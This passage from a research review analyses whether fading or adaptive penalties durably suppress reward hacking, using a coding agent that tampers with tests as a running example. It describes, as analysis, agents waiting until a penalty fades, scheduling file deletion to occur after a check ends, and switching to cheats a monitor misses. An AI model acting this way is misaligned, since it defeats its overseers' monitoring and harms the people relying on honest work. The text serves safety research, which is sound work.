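These theorems strongly support the postponement view because they cover learning from samples as well as exact updates, but they describe an infinite run. If p were exactly 1/t and the agent made one attempt per update, it would cheat only about 2.3 times on average between updates 1 million and 10 million. In a simulation in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a badly initialized policy stayed near an inferior action for about 8 million iterations, even with exact gradients.

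Other learning rules drop the factor that slows plain gradients. A natural-gradient update, for example, corrects for how sensitive the probabilities are to each score, so the scores move at the rate of the rewards themselves, as Barzdukas and colleagues note. In the running example, θ moves at the rate 0.2 − λ(t). With the same schedule as before, the delay is again 750 updates, so cheating is back at 10 percent at update 750. But by update 180, θ has fallen from −2.2 to about −114, and the probability of cheating is about 10^−50. That probability is below one in a million from about update 15 to update 692.

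A sampled run at that low point would almost certainly never produce the behavior again, since even a billion attempts would have only about one chance in 10^41 of containing a cheat. The exact calculation averages over possible runs, and its recovery comes almost entirely from the extremely rare runs that sample a cheat and make an enormous update in response, while the behavior does not recover in the others.

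Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, prove that lock-in of this kind is possible in a single-decision problem with noiseless, positive rewards. Sampled natural-gradient training has a positive probability of settling on any action, including the worst. They attribute this to a "vicious circle" in which drawing an action raises its probability so much that the next draw is likely to be the same action. Plain softmax updates avoid the circle and approach the best policy, though slowly. The paper also proves a trade-off for any learner that has only its own samples. It can either reach the best action with certainty, at a rate no better than 1/t, or learn faster with some chance of never finding that action.

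Whether extinction happens can depend on whether the training method subtracts a baseline, such as the policy's average reward, from each score before updating. Many methods do this, for reasons unrelated to safety. Without a baseline, every honest attempt in the natural-gradient example earns 0.8 and lowers θ by about 0.8, whether or not the penalty is active. If the agent makes one attempt per update and draws no cheats, θ falls by about 160 during the 200 penalized updates and keeps falling after the penalty is gone.

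With the average reward as a baseline, honest attempts score near zero once honesty is the norm, so θ stops falling. If the first attempt of the run were a cheat under the full penalty, the probability of cheating would fall from 10 percent to about one in 12,000. If the next cheat came only after the penalty had faded, it would raise θ by more than 2,000, and the agent would cheat on practically every attempt from then on. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that this kind of baseline lets sampled natural-gradient training reach the best policy. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) found that a smaller baseline makes an agent repeat the actions it has already drawn, while a larger one makes it "second-guess itself".

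Language-model training is hard to place between these cases. Mei, Dai and colleagues note that researchers often interpret two popular algorithms, TRPO and PPO, as forms of natural gradient, which favors lock-in. But many language-model methods compare each attempt with the average of its group, which works against lock-in.

### What happens when a language model starts near zero

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, varied the starting probability of a rewarded behavior in real language models. The behavior was a harmless one, producing a particular movie quote. They prepared three versions of each model: one trained on extra examples containing the quote, one unmodified, and one trained to suppress the quote to nearly zero. Reinforcement learning then rewarded an output only if it contained the whole quote, with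 a deduction for extra text. The table shows the share of 10,000 samples that contained the quote before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Quote encouraged | Unmodified | Quote suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.5% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 0% → 0% |

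Like cheating after the penalty has faded, the suppressed quote earns the highest reward available, but the model almost never tries it. The quote's rate stayed at zero in all four models. The unmodified Qwen2-7B, which started at 3.5 percent, made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then learned the quote almost perfectly. Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.5 percent and reached only 10 percent. The low point in the plain-gradient calculation, 0.9 percent, falls between those two starting rates.

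This is the best direct evidence here that rarity can protect against a standing incentive, but it has limits. Clay and colleagues suppressed the quote with supervised training, which acts on a behavior whether or not the model tries it. A reward penalty acts only on cheats the agent attempts, so it may suppress them less thoroughly. A count of zero in 10,000 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, and a behavior that common would appear in a production run with millions of attempts. Finally, a movie quote is an exact string of words, whereas there are many ways to cheat a test.

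The protection also weakened when the reward gave partial credit. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single competition math problem whose answer is 117. The unmodified model solved it 3.9 percent of the time before training, 10.2 percent after training that rewarded only correct answers, and 92.2 percent after training that also rewarded intermediate steps. The suppressed version never gave the right answer under either reward, but with partial credit its average reward rose to about 0.6, the score for either completing all five intermediate steps or answering 118. The model had apparently relearned most of the solution while still avoiding the answer it had learned not to give.

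Scoring the coding agent by the share of tests it passes gives this kind of partial credit. An agent that never deletes a whole test file might still weaken one check, get a slightly higher score, and progress to full cheating in small steps. If the test suite only passes or fails as a whole, there are no small score increases to lead the agent there.

### What brings a rare behavior back

Whether the fix lasts depends largely on exploration, which designers often add on purpose. An entropy bonus is an extra reward for keeping the policy's choices random. With a bonus of weight τ (tau), the log-odds of cheating under the best policy equal the reward for cheating minus the reward for not cheating, divided by τ. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* uses a τ of 0.2 in one experiment. At that value, if cheating earns 0.2 more than not cheating before any penalty,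 a penalty of 1 gives log-odds of −0.8/0.2 = −4, or a cheating rate of 1.8 percent. Once the penalty is gone, the log-odds are 0.2/0.2 = 1 and the rate is 73 percent. The bonus keeps cheating common enough for the change in reward to affect training. With τ at 0.05, the rate under the penalty would be about one in 9 million.

A designer who wants to extinguish the misbehavior could therefore remove the entropy bonus while the penalty is still at full weight, but the agent would then also stop discovering better honest solutions.

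Randomness can also return without a bonus. Clay and colleagues trained OLMo 3 models with random rewards. On 10,000 varied prompts, the models' outputs grew more random, and at around step 400 one model's scores collapsed on mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following. On 100 mathematics prompts, the outputs became slightly less random. Purely random rewards are an extreme case, but noisy scoring across many kinds of task might also raise the probability of outputs that a penalty had nearly eliminated.

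Training on new tasks can bring back a behavior that the old tasks did not reward. After training on questions labeled 2025, Barzdukas and colleagues trained the same model on questions labeled 2026, which only the third character answers. That character had supplied 5 percent of the original transcripts, and the second character had just displaced it. Within 500 steps, it rose to 96 percent of responses. A coding agent that has mostly stopped cheating on one set of tasks could relearn it in the same way if it still cheats occasionally and a new set rewards cheating more.

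A penalty may also never be applied to the behavior in some situations. In a simpler experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues trained a model on questions that were identical except for a label, A or B. The model responded half the time as Alice, who answers A questions and refuses B questions, and half the time as Bob, who does the reverse. When they then rewarded only correct answers to A questions, the model came to respond almost always as Alice. Accuracy on A rose from 40 to 63 percent, and accuracy on B fell from 40 percent to zero. Training had selected a whole character, including behavior it never scored. A penalty that selects a character who is honest throughout would therefore also fix tasks it never covered, but if the character is honest only where penalties apply, the cheating remains in other tasks.

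In Geodesic's last toy model, two patterns of reasoning with different motives produce the same behavior in training, so they earn the same reward. Whichever pattern starts out more common takes over. A run that ends with the good pattern has the same training scores as one that ends with the bad pattern until the situation changes.

Shared parameters can also carry a relearned habit from one task to another. In the model in *Physics of RL*, reinforcing a pattern of reasoning in one environment also makes it more likely in similar environments. Simulations suggest that a pattern with a very low starting probability can still become dominant if training covers enough different environments, and that the number needed grows in a regular way as the starting probability falls. The pattern here is reasoning about how to get reward, which could lead an agent to cheat in many ways. The model is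 a hypothesis, and *Physics of RL* lists several unrealistic assumptions behind it, such as that improvement at one way of solving a task never helps the other. If the model is roughly right, the (1 − p)ⁿ formula is too optimistic for large training runs, because p on the old task can rise without the agent ever cheating there.

Better optimizers could shorten the delay too. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei, 2026) treats slow escape from an inferior policy as a defect and proposes adjusting each update according to both how good and how surprising an action was. In simple problems, the escape time for an idealized version of the method grows only logarithmically with how rare the best action is relative to the dominant one, while plain gradients can take exponentially long. The proof does not carry over to networks with shared parameters, for which Mei gives a counterexample.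 In an image-classification test with such a network, the method still recovered from bad starting points faster than the standard one. A designer who relies on slow relearning to keep cheating from returning would have to recheck that assumption whenever the training algorithm changes.

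## The case for letting measured violations, not the clock, set the penalty

With a schedule, the designer must guess before training starts when the agent will no longer need the penalty. A constraint multiplier instead adjusts the penalty weight according to the measured cheating rate, so the weight rises again if cheating returns. This approach comes from constrained reinforcement learning, which researchers have tested mostly on simulated robots and, more recently, on language models.

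### A reward with a limit attached

An ordinary penalty puts a price on cheating, while a constrained problem sets a limit on it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, give the standard form, which is to find the policy π that

maximizes J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost, and d is the limit on J_C. If an attempt has a cost of 1 when the coding agent cheats and 0 otherwise, J_C is the agent's cheating rate p, and setting d to 0.05 limits cheating to at most 5 percent of attempts.

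The usual way to solve such a problem is to fold the limit into the reward, which gives an expression known as the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, this is just a penalized reward, because the policy has no effect on λd. The difference is that training also updates λ, the constraint multiplier. After each round of policy training, the program sets

λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_C − d))

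where K controls the speed. With K at 0.01 and a limit of 5 percent, a batch with 25 percent cheating raises the weight by 0.002, and a batch with none lowers it by 0.0005.

The same method works for language models. In Safe RLHF, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarizes, one model learns to score helpfulness from human preferences and supplies the reward. A second learns to score harmfulness and supplies the cost. Training limits the average cost.

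### When the weight can fall to zero

At the solution of a constrained problem, λ × (J_C − d) = 0, a condition called complementary slackness. If the penalty weight λ is positive, the agent's violations J_C are exactly at the limit d. The weight can therefore fall to zero only if the best policy would respect the limit without any penalty. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) derives the same rule for language-model agents with spending budgets. If the penalty weight on a budget settles above zero and below the weight's maximum, the agent overspends at exactly the permitted rate.

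A coding agent that cheats at rate p earns 0.8 + 0.2p on average, so its Lagrangian is

0.8 + 0.2p − λ(p − d) = 0.8 + λd + (0.2 − λ)p

Only the last term depends on the policy, and it changes sign at the familiar threshold of 0.2, below which cheating pays. At exactly 0.2, every cheating rate gives the same total. The best policy within the limit cheats at rate d, and only a weight of 0.2 is consistent with that. The answer is 0.2 whether the limit is 1 percent or 50 percent. (If the limit is zero, any weight of 0.2 or more will do.)

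At the optimum, lowering the penalty weight on a schedule removes the deterrent abruptly. The best policy stays the same as the weight drops from 1 to 0.3, but switches from never cheating to always cheating between 0.21 and 0.19. The correct weight falls only if the incentive to cheat falls. If honest work improves from 0.8 to 0.9, the weight should settle at 0.1, and if honest work reaches 1.0, it can go to zero. The designer doesn't have to know when this happens, because the measured cheating rate will bring the weight down.

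An entropy bonus makes this threshold less sharp. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) proves that with the bonus, penalties above a finite threshold make the policy's most likely actions safe, but no finite penalty reproduces the constrained solution exactly. With an entropy weight of 0.05, keeping the coding agent's cheating to 1 percent requires a penalty weight of about 0.43.

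A designer could also choose a weight above the threshold and leave it there. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called IP3O. IP3O gives a small reward for staying under the limit, and the reward turns smoothly into a penalty as violations cross it. By their theorem, the resulting policy also solves the constrained problem if the penalty weight is at least as large as the optimal multiplier. The match isn't exact in the running example. At a weight of 0.5 and a limit of 5 percent, the reward makes zero cheating the best policy, so the method is more cautious than the limit requires. In tests on three families of simulated tasks, IP3O had the fewest violations in two and came close to the best method in the third.

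### What happens when the weight drops

A multiplier that responds to violations can still allow many of them. The two-option model of the coding agent shows why, though this calculation is again an illustration and not a published result. It uses plain gradient updates, a limit of 5 percent and a K of 0.01, and it starts with the agent at the limit and the penalty at zero.

| Update (approximate) | Penalty weight | Cheating rate |
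|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5%, rising |
| 155 | 0.2 | 40% (highest point) |
| 310 | 0.4 | 5%, falling |
| 945 | 0.2 | 1.1% (lowest point) |
| 1,580 | 0 | 5%, rising |

The cycle repeats indefinitely. Cheating grows whenever the weight is below 0.2, and the weight rises only as violations accumulate, so stopping the growth takes time. Over a full cycle the agent cheats in 5 percent of attempts, which meets the limit on average, but its cheating rate is above the limit about a fifth of the time.

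Stooke and colleagues saw such overshoot or oscillation in most of the environments they tried. In one run with a four-legged robot, the cost and the weight swung up and down throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart, as they do in the table. They also raised the cost limit partway through some runs, from 10 to 35 in one environment and from 50 to 100 in another, and the cost rose. This is close to a deliberate test of withdrawing a penalty, and the agents did not keep the stricter behavior they had learned. But those agents still incurred costs regularly under the tighter limit, so they kept experiencing what the penalty discouraged. The result is weak evidence about misbehavior that a penalty has made extremely rare.

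*Learning When to Act* (2026) trains agents to decide how long a controller can wait before its next action, with a penalty multiplier meant to hold violations to 1 percent. On a pendulum task, the best saved version of the agent committed serious violations 8 percent of the time and the final version 43 percent, because the multiplier failed to hold. The standard deviation across runs was 49 percentage points.

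Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain why even the correct weight may not determine the policy. In their example, a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in another. At the correct weights, all three regions give the same reward, so the robot scores equally well however it divides its time. Training instead alternates between policies that each violate some requirement, although the robot's time is divided correctly when averaged across them.

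Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the robot's behavior over time will meet every requirement if the weights keep updating, but not that any single policy from the run will. That matters to a designer who stops training and releases the latest network. If the coding agent's training stopped at update 155 in the table, the released agent would cheat in 40 percent of attempts. Their solution gives the policy the current weights as an input and keeps updating them while the agent is in use, which requires measuring violations during use too. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) raises the same objection for language models and adds that averaging the policies from a run is not practical for a large network. It uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected cost exceeds the limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026)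 keeps the multipliers but changes the updates so that the last policy, not just the average, provably converges.

### Damping the swings

Stooke and colleagues traced the oscillation to the update rule, which sums past violations. Control engineers call this integral control, and it reacts late because the sum stays low when a new violation begins and high after the violation ends. They added two terms:

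λ = max(0, K_P × current violation + K_I × accumulated violation + K_D × latest increase in cost)

The proportional term, with coefficient K_P, responds immediately to a violation. The derivative term, with coefficient K_D, responds to a rising cost even before the agent reaches the limit. Together with the integral term, they form PID control, a standard method for controlling systems such as thermostats and motors. In the coding example, adding a proportional term with K_P at 1 pushes the weight past 0.2 as soon as cheating reaches 25 percent, whatever happened earlier. Each swing is then smaller than the last, and the system settles at a weight of 0.2 and a cheating rate of 5 percent.

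The experiments used Safety Gym, where a simulated robot moves toward goals across a floor scattered with hazards. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and touching a hazard adds to the cost. Stooke and colleagues used four environments, with limits on the cost per episode from 25 to 200, and tried a wide range of values for K_I with K_P at 0, 0.25 and 1. They measured the total violation over all of training, averaging four runs for each setting. In all four environments, the proportional term reduced that total whenever K_I was below 0.1. Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but the weight then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. They demonstrated the derivative term in one environment, where it prevented overshoot.

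Later researchers had less success with PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers, even after considerable tuning. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), reducing K_D from 1 to 0.001 on the CarPush task raised the violation rate from 51 to 99.8 percent. *LOCU* (2026) reports that the weight's behavior depends heavily on the coefficients.

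*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds extra weight only while the agent is over its limit. The extra weight depends on how strongly the cost responds to policy changes, so the correction is gentle where a small change could overshoot. The paper compares methods on nine simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25, using end-of-training results from five runs per task.

| Method | Tasks within the limit | PointGoal: reward (cost) | HalfCheetah: reward (cost) |
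|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiplier | 5 of 9 | 21.8 (22.0) | 1,841 (24.6) |
| PID multiplier | 5 of 9 | 6.4 (25.1) | 2,798 (24.2) |
| CSPO | 9 of 9 | 23.8 (23.7) | 2,008 (15.5) |

Most violations of the limit were small. CSPO was the most reliable, but on HalfCheetah the PID method earned more reward while staying within the limit. Belouadah and colleagues note that CSPO needs accurate estimates of how the policy affects the cost, and that these become noisy when costs are sparse. That would be a problem for a coding agent that cheats once in a thousand attempts.

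### Penalties that change with the policy

All these methods require the designer to know in advance what to measure. But a language model trained on a learned reward may find flaws in that reward that nobody has listed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Dynalize, a system that writes new penalties during training.

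Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses with their reward scores, looks for bad habits in the higher-scoring ones, and can add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model then checks every response against the list, and each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5 from the response's reward. The program removes a penalty when no sampled response triggers it. The weight on each penalty never changes, but which penalties are on the list depends on measured behavior.

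Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, counseling patients and writing short stories. They used outside benchmarks to estimate real quality. The table gives average scores late in training, with the best score at any point in parentheses.

| Training reward | Counseling (MindEval, 1–6) | Stories (EQ-Bench, 0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward alone | 3.39 (3.69) | 56.0 (58.9) |
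| Learned reward with Dynalize | 3.84 (3.92) | 60.8 (62.1) |

When training used the learned reward alone, the reward score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. Eventually, about 60 percent of counseling replies started with "Okay," and almost every story contained the word "galactic." The same model proposed penalties and judged the benchmarks, which could have favored Dynalize, but two other judges confirmed its lead in counseling.

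The removed penalties test whether a temporary penalty can fix a habit, because the learned reward still favored the behavior after the penalty was gone. Dynalize wrote 20 penalties for counseling and 15 for stories. It kept the penalties for the most common counseling habits, which never disappeared, and dropped those for several rarer habits that disappeared within a few steps. Across both tasks, it had to bring back only one penalty, for padding stories, which it introduced at step 25 and again at step 45.

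This is mildly encouraging for people who expect lasting fixes, but the test was short. Similar penalties still on the list may have discouraged some of the same habits as the removed ones, and someone reading 32 of the 512 responses could miss a habit that had returned at a low rate. The removal rule is also looser than complementary slackness, because a habit that is absent while penalized might return without the penalty.

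### What a measured penalty depends on

The most practical objection is that someone has to keep measuring violations. Dynalize runs a second model on every training response, which takes extra computing power. The limit also has to be achievable. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents controlled a building's heating under a rule that allowed no discomfort. Some episodes began with the building already too cold or too hot, so no policy could comply. The multiplier climbed to its cap of 100 in all ten runs, fifty times the largest fixed weight in the comparison, and the agents used more energy as a result. A coding monitor with a false alarm rate of 1 percent would cause the same problem if the designer set a limit of 0.5 percent.

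Measuring only the average can hide rare but severe violations. On a car-driving task in *Saute RL*, the agent with a PID multiplier had an average safety cost of about 14, but the worst 1 percent of episodes had costs of 83 or more. With the paper's own method, the agent observes how much of its safety budget is left during each episode. This method reduced the average cost to 0.2 and the 99th percentile to zero, with a small loss of reward.

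The agent may also learn to exploit the measurement. If a monitor misses half of all cheats at random, the multiplier still rises to the necessary 0.4 by itself, but the real cheating rate is twice the limit. If the monitor misses one particular kind of cheat, the agent can switch to that kind and avoid the penalty. Measured violations and the multiplier then both fall to zero, even though the agent cheats all the time.

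Dynalize keeps looking for new flaws, though it can penalize only habits that already appear in the responses. Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the counseling reward model itself by retraining it with about 15,000 new comparisons that marked the discovered habits as bad. The policy still exploited the retrained model, mostly in different ways.

Even with a perfect monitor, a penalty weight of zero doesn't show that the problem is fixed. In the two-option model, an agent that starts out cheating once in a thousand attempts takes about 4,900 updates without a penalty to reach a cheating rate of 5 percent. If the limit were 5 percent, the weight would stay at zero throughout, just as it would if the incentive to cheat had disappeared. Unlike a scheduled weight, it would rise again once cheating passed the limit, but only if the designers were still measuring.

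## Can the agent wait until a penalty fades within an episode?

A penalty that fades during each episode, rather than between training updates, can lead the agent to postpone misbehavior until later in the episode.

### When waiting pays

Suppose an agent can misbehave once per episode for a gain of 1. The penalty at step t, counting from zero, is 5 × 0.8^t, and the discount factor is 0.99. (This example and the calculations that build on it are illustrations, not published results.) Measured from the start of the episode, misbehaving at step t is worth

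0.99^t × (1 − 5 × 0.8^t)

At step 0 this is −4. The penalty is still 1.05 at step 7, slightly more than the gain, and falls to 0.84 at step 8, so misbehavior first pays there. But the agent can do better by holding out. Another step of waiting removes a fifth of the remaining penalty and costs only a 1 percent discount. For a gain g, a discount factor γ and a penalty that keeps a fraction d of its size at each step, waiting is worthwhile as long as the penalty exceeds

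g(1 − γ) / (1 − γd)

In the example this is about 0.048. The penalty drops below it at step 21, where misbehaving is worth 0.77.

An episode that ends by step 7 is therefore fully protected. If the last step falls between 8 and 20, the agent does best by misbehaving on that step, and in any longer episode it does best by misbehaving at step 21. The table shows how the timing changes in an episode with no time limit.

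| Share of penalty kept per step | Discount factor | First step that pays | Best step | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 8 | 21 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 8 | 12 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 3 | 8 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 16 | 38 | 0.62 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 161 | 229 | 0.05 |

Without a time limit, misbehavior eventually becomes profitable in every row. Raising the initial penalty from 5 to 5,000 delays both the first profitable step and the best step by only 31 steps.

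Discounting or a slow fade can still deter the agent if misbehavior has some other drawback. Suppose preparing for it takes effort at the start of the episode, which lowers the agent's reward by 0.2. The agent in the first row would still misbehave, but the agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and the one facing the slowest fade would not. A risk that the opportunity disappears works like extra discounting. With a 9 percent chance of losing it at each step, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 behaves almost as if the factor were 0.9.

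If the agent can misbehave repeatedly, it has no reason to wait until step 21. It starts at step 8 and misbehaves at every later step.

For the coding agent, t might count tool calls. If the penalty for cheating starts at 0.5 and halves every ten calls, it falls below the incentive of 0.2 at call 14. The agent can reach call 14 by rereading files. Without discounting, these extra calls don't reduce its return, and the best time to cheat is the last call allowed. A limit of 13 calls would prevent this, but it might also prevent honest solutions to hard tasks.

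### The term that fades slowest

Feinberg and Shwartz studied problems like the waiting example in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994), where the total reward is a sum of several rewards with different discount factors. In the waiting example, the gain is multiplied by 0.99 at each step and the penalty by 0.99 × 0.8, or 0.792. They proved that with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy stops depending on time after a certain step.

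Carmon and Shwartz (2008), in *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*, extended this result to a wider class of discount functions. They also showed how to calculate a step after which an optimal policy takes only actions that would be optimal if the slowest-fading term were the only one. In the example, that term is the gain from misbehaving, so an agent that has waited that long should misbehave immediately. Their formula compares the smallest possible loss from a mistake on the slow term (0.01, from waiting one step) with the most that the remaining penalty could matter (5 × 0.8^n at step n). This puts the switch at step 28 at the latest, while the exact answer is 21.

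The result depends on how the penalty fades. Carmon and Shwartz give a counterexample in which an agent repeatedly chooses between a two-step loop with a reward of 3 and a four-step loop with a reward of 4, and rewards count double on every sixth step. No optimal policy ever becomes stationary, because the best choice always depends on when the next double step comes. A penalty that returned at regular intervals, like a scheduled audit, could likewise give an agent a permanent reason to base its actions on the time.

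Replacing the penalty with a limit still lets the agent wait if the cost fades. In *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, Feinberg and Shwartz prove a similar result for problems with limits on discounted costs. If at least one policy meets the limits, some optimal policy eventually stops depending on the time step, although it may need to randomize before then. If the designer caps the expected discounted penalty in the waiting example at 0.02, the best plan is to misbehave at step 23 with a probability of about 30 percent, and otherwise at step 24.

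An agent can also become less cautious over time even if no penalty fades. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) calculates the best policy for a risk-averse agent with a discount factor of 0.95. This policy makes one choice for the first four steps, then switches to the choice a risk-neutral agent would make. The switch happens because discounting makes later stakes smaller, which weakens the effect of risk aversion.

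### Whether a learner would find the delay

These theorems show that an optimal policy can involve waiting, but they don't show that a trained agent would learn to wait.

An agent that can't tell what step it is on can't time its misbehavior. Suppose it misbehaves with the same probability at every step until it has done so once. At 5 percent per step, it loses 0.17 on average by misbehaving, so training pushes the probability down. Below about 3.8 percent it gains on average, and the gain peaks at 0.27 when the probability is about 1.15 percent. Hiding the step therefore removes only about two-thirds of the gain from misbehaving. Feinberg and Shwartz show more generally that policies that ignore the current step can fall short of the optimum by a fixed amount, even if they randomize. Hiding the step from a language model would be hard, since the model normally sees its own earlier output.

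An agent that does know the step must still try misbehaving late in an episode to learn that doing so increases its reward. If it has only misbehaved early, its neural network may generalize the heavy penalty to later steps, and the agent may stop trying before it discovers when the penalty is low. The fix could then last, for the reason given earlier for rare behaviors.

An experiment could distinguish these outcomes by recording when trained agents misbehave. If they have learned to wait, slowing the fade from 0.8 to 0.9 should move the step at which they most often misbehave from about 21 toward 38. If they have stopped trying, it should make little difference.

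### Side effects after the check

An agent can also wait out a side-effect penalty whose weight doesn't fade. This kind of penalty applies to changes that the task didn't require, often identified by comparing the environment with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. If the comparison stops at a fixed step, the agent faces the full penalty until then and none afterwards.

With the gain and discount from the waiting example, the agent's best plan is to act on the first unchecked step, which is worth 0.37 even after a 100-step check. A coding agent might not need to wait. During the checked period, it could schedule a job to delete another team's files after the check ends. A monitor that compares only the files would not detect the damage before the check ends, so the designer would also have to penalize scheduling the job.

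The designer could penalize a side effect at every step it lasts instead of once. That increases the total penalty for early damage, but it doesn't prevent the agent from waiting if the penalty fades. If the penalty for each step of damage is 5 × 0.8^t, causing permanent damage first becomes worthwhile for the agent at step 15 instead of 8, and the best time is step 28 instead of 21.

### Fading a potential

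A fading shaping term can behave in two very different ways, depending on where the designer puts the weight. In Devlin and Kudenko's form for changing potentials, which keeps the optimal policies the same, the shaping reward is

γΦ(s′, t+1) − Φ(s, t)

The program adds the potential of a state when the agent arrives and subtracts the same number when it leaves, even if the potential has changed in the meantime.

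They tested this in a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps, using potentials that never stopped changing. One agent received a new random potential between 0 and 50 at every step. Another received a random potential between 0 and its distance from the goal, which tended to reward moving away from the goal. In 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, both agents learned the 41-step route, though more slowly than agents without shaping. Some researchers had believed that an agent could not converge until its potential stopped changing.

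A designer who wants to fade an ordinary shaping term might simply multiply it by a falling weight λ_t, so that the reward is λ_t[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]. Bahrpeyma points out that this loses the guarantee. The discounted total is

Σ γ^(t+1) λ_t Φ(s_(t+1)) − Σ γ^t λ_t Φ(s_t)

with both sums starting at t = 0. Taking the first term out of the second sum and renumbering the rest gives

−λ_0 Φ(s_0) + Σ γ^(t+1) (λ_t − λ_(t+1)) Φ(s_(t+1))

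The policy can affect the remaining sum but not the starting term. Because the weight is falling, λ_t − λ_(t+1) is positive, so the agent receives a bonus in states with positive potential and a deduction in states with negative potential. The amount at each step depends on how much the weight has just dropped. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that such repeated bonuses can favor longer episodes or delayed endings.

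To keep the guarantee, the designer has to put the weight inside the potential, which gives γλ_(t+1)Φ(s′) − λ_tΦ(s). Bahrpeyma found that none of the scheduled methods in that review did this. The table compares the two versions when the agent's first move takes it into an unsafe state with a potential of −5. The weight is 0.8^t and there is no discounting.

| | Weight multiplies the whole term | Weight is inside the potential |
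|---|---|---|
| Entering | −5 | −4 |
| Leaving on the next move | +4 | +4 |
| Total for a brief visit | −1 | 0 |
| Total for staying forever | −5 | 0 |

When the weight is inside the potential, an agent that stays gets its 4 back in amounts of 0.8, 0.64 and so on as the penalty fades, so the correct formula deters nothing. The version that breaks the guarantee does act as a penalty, but an agent that enters at step t and stays loses 5 × 0.8^t, exactly as in the waiting example, so it can wait out this penalty too.

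This leftover arises only if the weight changes within an episode. If the weight changes only between episodes, it stays constant during each one and the terms cancel as usual. For agents that relearn from stored experience, Bahrpeyma warns that updating only the arrival half of a stored shaping reward breaks the cancellation. Müller and Kudenko avoid this in their image-based method by recomputing all the stored shaping rewards whenever the potential changes.

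### What happens at the last step

Cancellation also fails if an episode ends in a state whose potential isn't zero, because the final potential is left over and the agent's choices affect which state comes last. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent is one move away from two exits. The first exit has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the agent's current state has a potential of zero, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the first exit has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

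Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, including when a time limit cuts it off. The same state can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it partway through another episode. An earlier proposal, to give no shaping reward on the last move, doesn't work because the same imbalance can arise one state earlier.

Müller and Kudenko follow Grześ's rule and also keep every potential below 0.9 when the goal is worth 1. The last move subtracts the potential of the state the agent leaves, so without this cap, reaching the goal could bring a negative reward. Müller and Kudenko want the learner to have a clear incentive to finish, though the cap does not change which policies are optimal.

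Breaking Grześ's rule would make the penalty effective for the coding agent. If tampering with the tests leads to a final state with a potential of −5 and the program never cancels that penalty, cheating earns 1 − 5 = −4 and honest work earns 0.8. But if the potential is also multiplied by 0.8 at each step, the remaining penalty depends on when the episode ends. At step 14 it is 0.22, which still exceeds the extra 0.2 that cheating would earn without a penalty, but at step 15 it is 0.18. An agent that can extend the episode from step 14 to step 15 can therefore earn more by cheating than by working honestly.

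## Does loosening a KL penalty bring reward hacking back?

A KL penalty discourages a model from moving away from a reference model, whether or not the move involves misbehavior. In theory, loosening the penalty brings reward hacking back, and a short formula predicts how much. Experimental results on language models are more mixed, partly because two training runs with the same theoretical optimum can take different paths and end up with different policies.

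### The policy that a KL penalty favors

Training with a KL penalty maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL distance from the reference model. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, derives the policy that does this best. For each response y with reward r(y),

best probability of y = reference probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the training objective by −β and regrouping its terms turns it into the KL distance between the current policy and this one, plus a constant. That distance is zero only when the two policies are identical, so no other policy does as well.

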